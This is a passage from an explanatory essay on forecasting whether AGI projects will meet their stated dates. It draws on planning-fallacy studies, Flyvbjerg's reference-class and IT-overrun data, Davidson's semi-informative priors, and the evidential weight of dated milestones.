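How far a result should move a factor depends on how much more likely that result is when the claim is true. Suppose the reasoning experiment would succeed 80% of the time if no idea is missing and 30% of the time if one is. After a success, the first factor becomes:

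(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

The overall chance of meeting the date then rises from 10% to about 15%. After a failure, the factor drops to 0.22 and the overall chance to about 4%.

### The planning fallacy

The schedule factor is easy to overestimate because people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students close to finishing their final-year theses when they would hand them in. The students gave a best guess, a date if everything went as well as possible, and a date if everything went as badly as possible.

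| Prediction | Average days predicted | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, excluding four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted for the worst case.

Students who predicted a longer time did generally take longer (the correlation was 0.77). A builder's estimates may likewise reliably show which of two components will take longer, even if they poorly predict when either will be ready.

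The students' confidence was also too high. In a second study, students were on average 74% sure they would finish an academic task by the time they predicted, but only 37% did. In a third, students thought aloud while predicting. Roughly 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% about what might go wrong, and 1% about past problems. Wang reasoned in much the same way when he went through the missing parts of NARS and explained how he would build each one.

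Buehler and colleagues removed the optimistic bias from people's predictions without making them more accurate. They gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment to complete within a week or two. Before predicting when they would finish, some students had to work out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habits, and describe how that could happen. Of these students, 60% finished by their predicted time, compared with 29% of those without the instructions. But the average error was about the same, 1.9 days against 1.8, because some predictions were too late instead of too early. A builder who makes the same correction can expect a less biased probability, but the predicted date is likely to be off by about as much as before.

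Outsiders make the opposite mistake. In another of these experiments, people who predicted somebody else's finishing time guessed too late. The tasks in these experiments were all small, but *Backward planning*, a later paper, cites evidence of the same bias in work-related tasks.

### Reference-class forecasting

A reference class is a set of similar past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to predict the outcome of a new one. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes three steps: choose a class of comparable projects, find the distribution of their results, and place the new project within it. The past results already reflect whatever went wrong in those projects, so the forecaster doesn't try to imagine what will go wrong in the new one.

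Flyvbjerg retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a team on a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each team member wrote down how long they thought it would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on and took eight more years, and schools rarely used the result. The expert had known about the other teams when he wrote down his first estimate, but he hadn't thought to use that knowledge.

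Ordinary software projects are a better reference class for the schedule factor than earlier AGI projects such as Cyc. This factor assumes that no idea is missing, and Cyc may have run late because one was. Developers of ordinary software usually know how to build it and can still finish late.

In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues collected data on 5,392 IT projects, including both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost what its managers had estimated, but the mean was 1.8 times the estimate because a minority went far over budget. In their *Author's clarification* (2023), they report that 1,870 projects (40%) cost more than planned and 495 (11%) cost more than twice the planned amount.

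The researchers also had schedules for 962 projects, and found that delays follow a power law, in which extreme cases are far more common than in a bell curve. Their fitted values imply that, among projects that take more than 1.08 times as long as planned, the share that take more than x times as long is:

(x / 1.08)^(−2.3)

That gives chances of about 24% that a project takes more than twice its planned time and 10% that it takes more than three times. It also means the later a project already is, the longer its remaining delay is likely to be. If a ten-year plan behaves like these projects and is already a year late, it has about a one in four chance of taking more than twenty years. If it is still unfinished after fifteen years, roughly where Wang's plan stands now, the chance is about one in two.

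The real risk is probably greater, because the data leave out cancelled projects and only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to share their records. An AGI project that runs out of money would not appear in such a sample, so a builder who assumes full funding should say so.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the extreme overruns come from dependencies between components. They simulated projects with 300 components, about half of which affected no others, while one directly affected 75. In each of 5,000 runs, one random component went over budget and passed the overrun on to the components that depended on it. The distribution of total costs had a tail much like that of real projects. This shows only that dependencies could produce the pattern, but it is a reason for caution about designs like OpenCog, whose parts are supposed to work closely together.

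Finished software projects also often deliver less than people expected. McKinsey's *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value* reports that IT projects with initial budgets above $15 million ran, on average, 7% over time and 45% over budget, and delivered 56% less value than predicted. The last figure is relevant when a builder estimates the chance that a system will pass the agreed test.

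Flyvbjerg concedes that a reference class is harder to choose for unfamiliar technology, and builders may object that AGI has none because nobody has built one before. But people claim far too easily that their projects are unique. For *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate their projects' uniqueness on a ten-point scale. Each extra point was associated with five more percentage points of cost overrun, and the researchers found a precedent for all 59 projects rated seven or higher. One manager gave a ten to the first Czech installation of a standard warehouse program that the company had already installed for clients at nearly 1,000 other sites.

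An AGI project is closer to unique than a Czech warehouse, but an imperfect reference class can still set a minimum for the risk. In 2004 a Swedish official had to estimate the cost of dismantling nuclear power plants, with no earlier programmes for comparison. He or she proposed using Flyvbjerg's data on roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a floor, assuming that nuclear work would be riskier. AGI builders can use data on software projects in the same way. The 0.4 in the example lies between the 60% of IT projects that kept to their budgets and the 30% of students who met their best guess, and it may be too high for a ten-year project without a close precedent.

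### Semi-informative priors

The chance that no idea is missing is harder to estimate, because there are no finished AGIs to learn from. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) offers a starting point that needs very little knowledge. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort people put into the field and that nobody has built AGI.

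Under a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, something that has failed n times in a row has a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding next time. This is a problem before anybody has tried, because n is 0 and the chance is 1/2. Someone using the rule in 1956, counting each year as one attempt, would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% within ten years.

Davidson replaces the 1/2 with a more plausible first-year chance, 1/N. In the simplest version of his method, the chance in the next year after n years without success is 1/(N + n). With N = 300 and 70 years without success, that is 1/370, followed by 1/371 if the next year fails too, and so on. The chance that all of the next ten years fail is:

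369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

All the numbers between the first and the last cancel out. The chance of success within ten years is therefore 10/379, or 2.6%.

The 1/300 is a judgment based on several reference classes. Davidson lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields eventually achieved, in a median of 75 years, and adjusts for having picked only successes. He also considers how often inventions transform society and how often mathematicians settle well-known conjectures (about 1 in 170 per conjecture per year). He calls these arguments fairly weak and prefers a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. After 70 years without success, that range gives a probability of between 0.9% and 5.6% for success in the next ten years.

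The 70 years of failure make little difference in this model. Without them, the ten-year chance would be 10/309, or 3.2%. The low figure comes almost entirely from the first guess, though people often cite AI's long history of failure as a strong reason to doubt that AGI is near.

The result also depends on what counts as a try. Davidson's central estimate in 2021 was a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 if each calendar year counted as one try. The estimate rose to 8% when he defined a try by growth in research effort, and to 15% when he defined it by growth in computing power, because both were growing fast. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

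A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the method, objects that a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and has no sensible probability. Davidson partly avoids this problem by choosing the first-year chance to fit a longer period, such as the first 50 years, so that it hardly matters whether each trial lasts a month or a year. The forecaster still has to guess how hard AGI looked at the beginning.

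The 2.6% is for the whole field, so it is a rough ceiling for a builder with no special evidence. If the schedule and test factors are 0.4 and 0.5, 2.6% implies only about a 13% chance that no idea is missing, because 0.13 × 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.026. To justify putting that chance at 50% instead, a builder needs evidence that is six or seven times as likely if no idea is missing as if one is.

Such evidence may exist. Davidson says the method leaves out how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is improving, which some people consider the most important evidence. Someone who knew only that AGI hadn't arrived would treat 2026 like 1966, even though AI wrote software and proved the Unique Games Conjecture in 2026. The rate for mathematical conjectures also comes from a time when people had to solve them without AI.

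The method also requires a clear way to tell each year whether AGI exists. If Brockman and Huang were right in September, AGI already exists, so there have been only 69 failures and there is nothing left to forecast. Davidson's definition requires programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. By that standard there have probably been 70 failures, because the best models still couldn't do Epoch AI's work as well as an employee. But a builder with an easier definition can't use the 2.6%.

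### What dated milestones are worth

A dated milestone is a result that a builder promises by a stated time, well before the final system is due. If a builder gives each of ten milestones an 80% chance and a sceptic gives each 50%, meeting one milestone favours the builder's forecast over the sceptic's by a ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which is weak evidence. An onlooker who trusted them equally before should now place about 62% of their trust in the builder.

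If the milestones are independent, their ratios multiply. Ten successes favour the builder by 1.6¹⁰, or about 110 to 1. Each miss multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so it cancels nearly two successes:

| Milestones met out of ten | Odds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 110 to 1 for the builder |
| 9 | 27 to 1 for the builder |
| 8 | 7 to 1 for the builder |
| 7 | 1.7 to 1 for the builder |
| 6 | 2.3 to 1 for the sceptic |

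A builder whose 80% forecasts are perfectly calibrated will meet eight out of ten on average. Meeting eight favors an 80% success rate over a 50% one by about 7 to 1, while meeting all ten favors it by about 110 to 1, so even a very good forecaster should expect odds closer to 7 to 1. Meeting a single target, such as OpenAI's research intern, can't establish much of a record. Neither can meeting ten targets if they all depend on the same trend or the same delivery of chips.

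These odds measure who forecasts milestones better. If the builder and the sceptic gave different numbers because they disagree about whether an idea is missing, the odds are also evidence on that question. In that case, four successes favour the builder's view by 1.6⁴, or about 6.6 to 1, which raises the first factor from 13% to 50%.

The main objection is that the milestones may not lie on the path to AGI. Lenat's team could have met a target for the number of facts in Cyc every year for ten years without showing that the system would ever learn by itself. Goertzel's idea of cognitive synergy gives another reason to distrust milestones, since a sound design might produce few results until it is nearly complete. Davidson's method deliberately avoids judging that "X of Y key steps" are complete, which suits anyone who doubts that people know what the steps are.

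This objection reduces the value of milestones but doesn't remove it. If there is only a 50% chance that the four milestones are relevant to the missing idea, the first factor rises from 13% to about 31%, the average of 13% and 50%, rather than all the way to 50%. The overall chance of meeting the date is then about 6%. Even milestones that turn out to be irrelevant to AGI show whether the team delivers what it plans on time.

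Builders can also let sceptics choose some of the milestones. A sceptic who thinks an idea is missing should be able to name a task that the system will fail without it, and the builder can then predict when the system will do that task. In 2011 Goertzel could have asked Wang for a date by which NARS would find useful chains of reasoning among millions of possible ones. If NARS had done it on time, Goertzel would have found it hard to call the result irrelevant. If it hadn't, Wang would have had a reason to revise his ten-year estimate long before the ten years were up.
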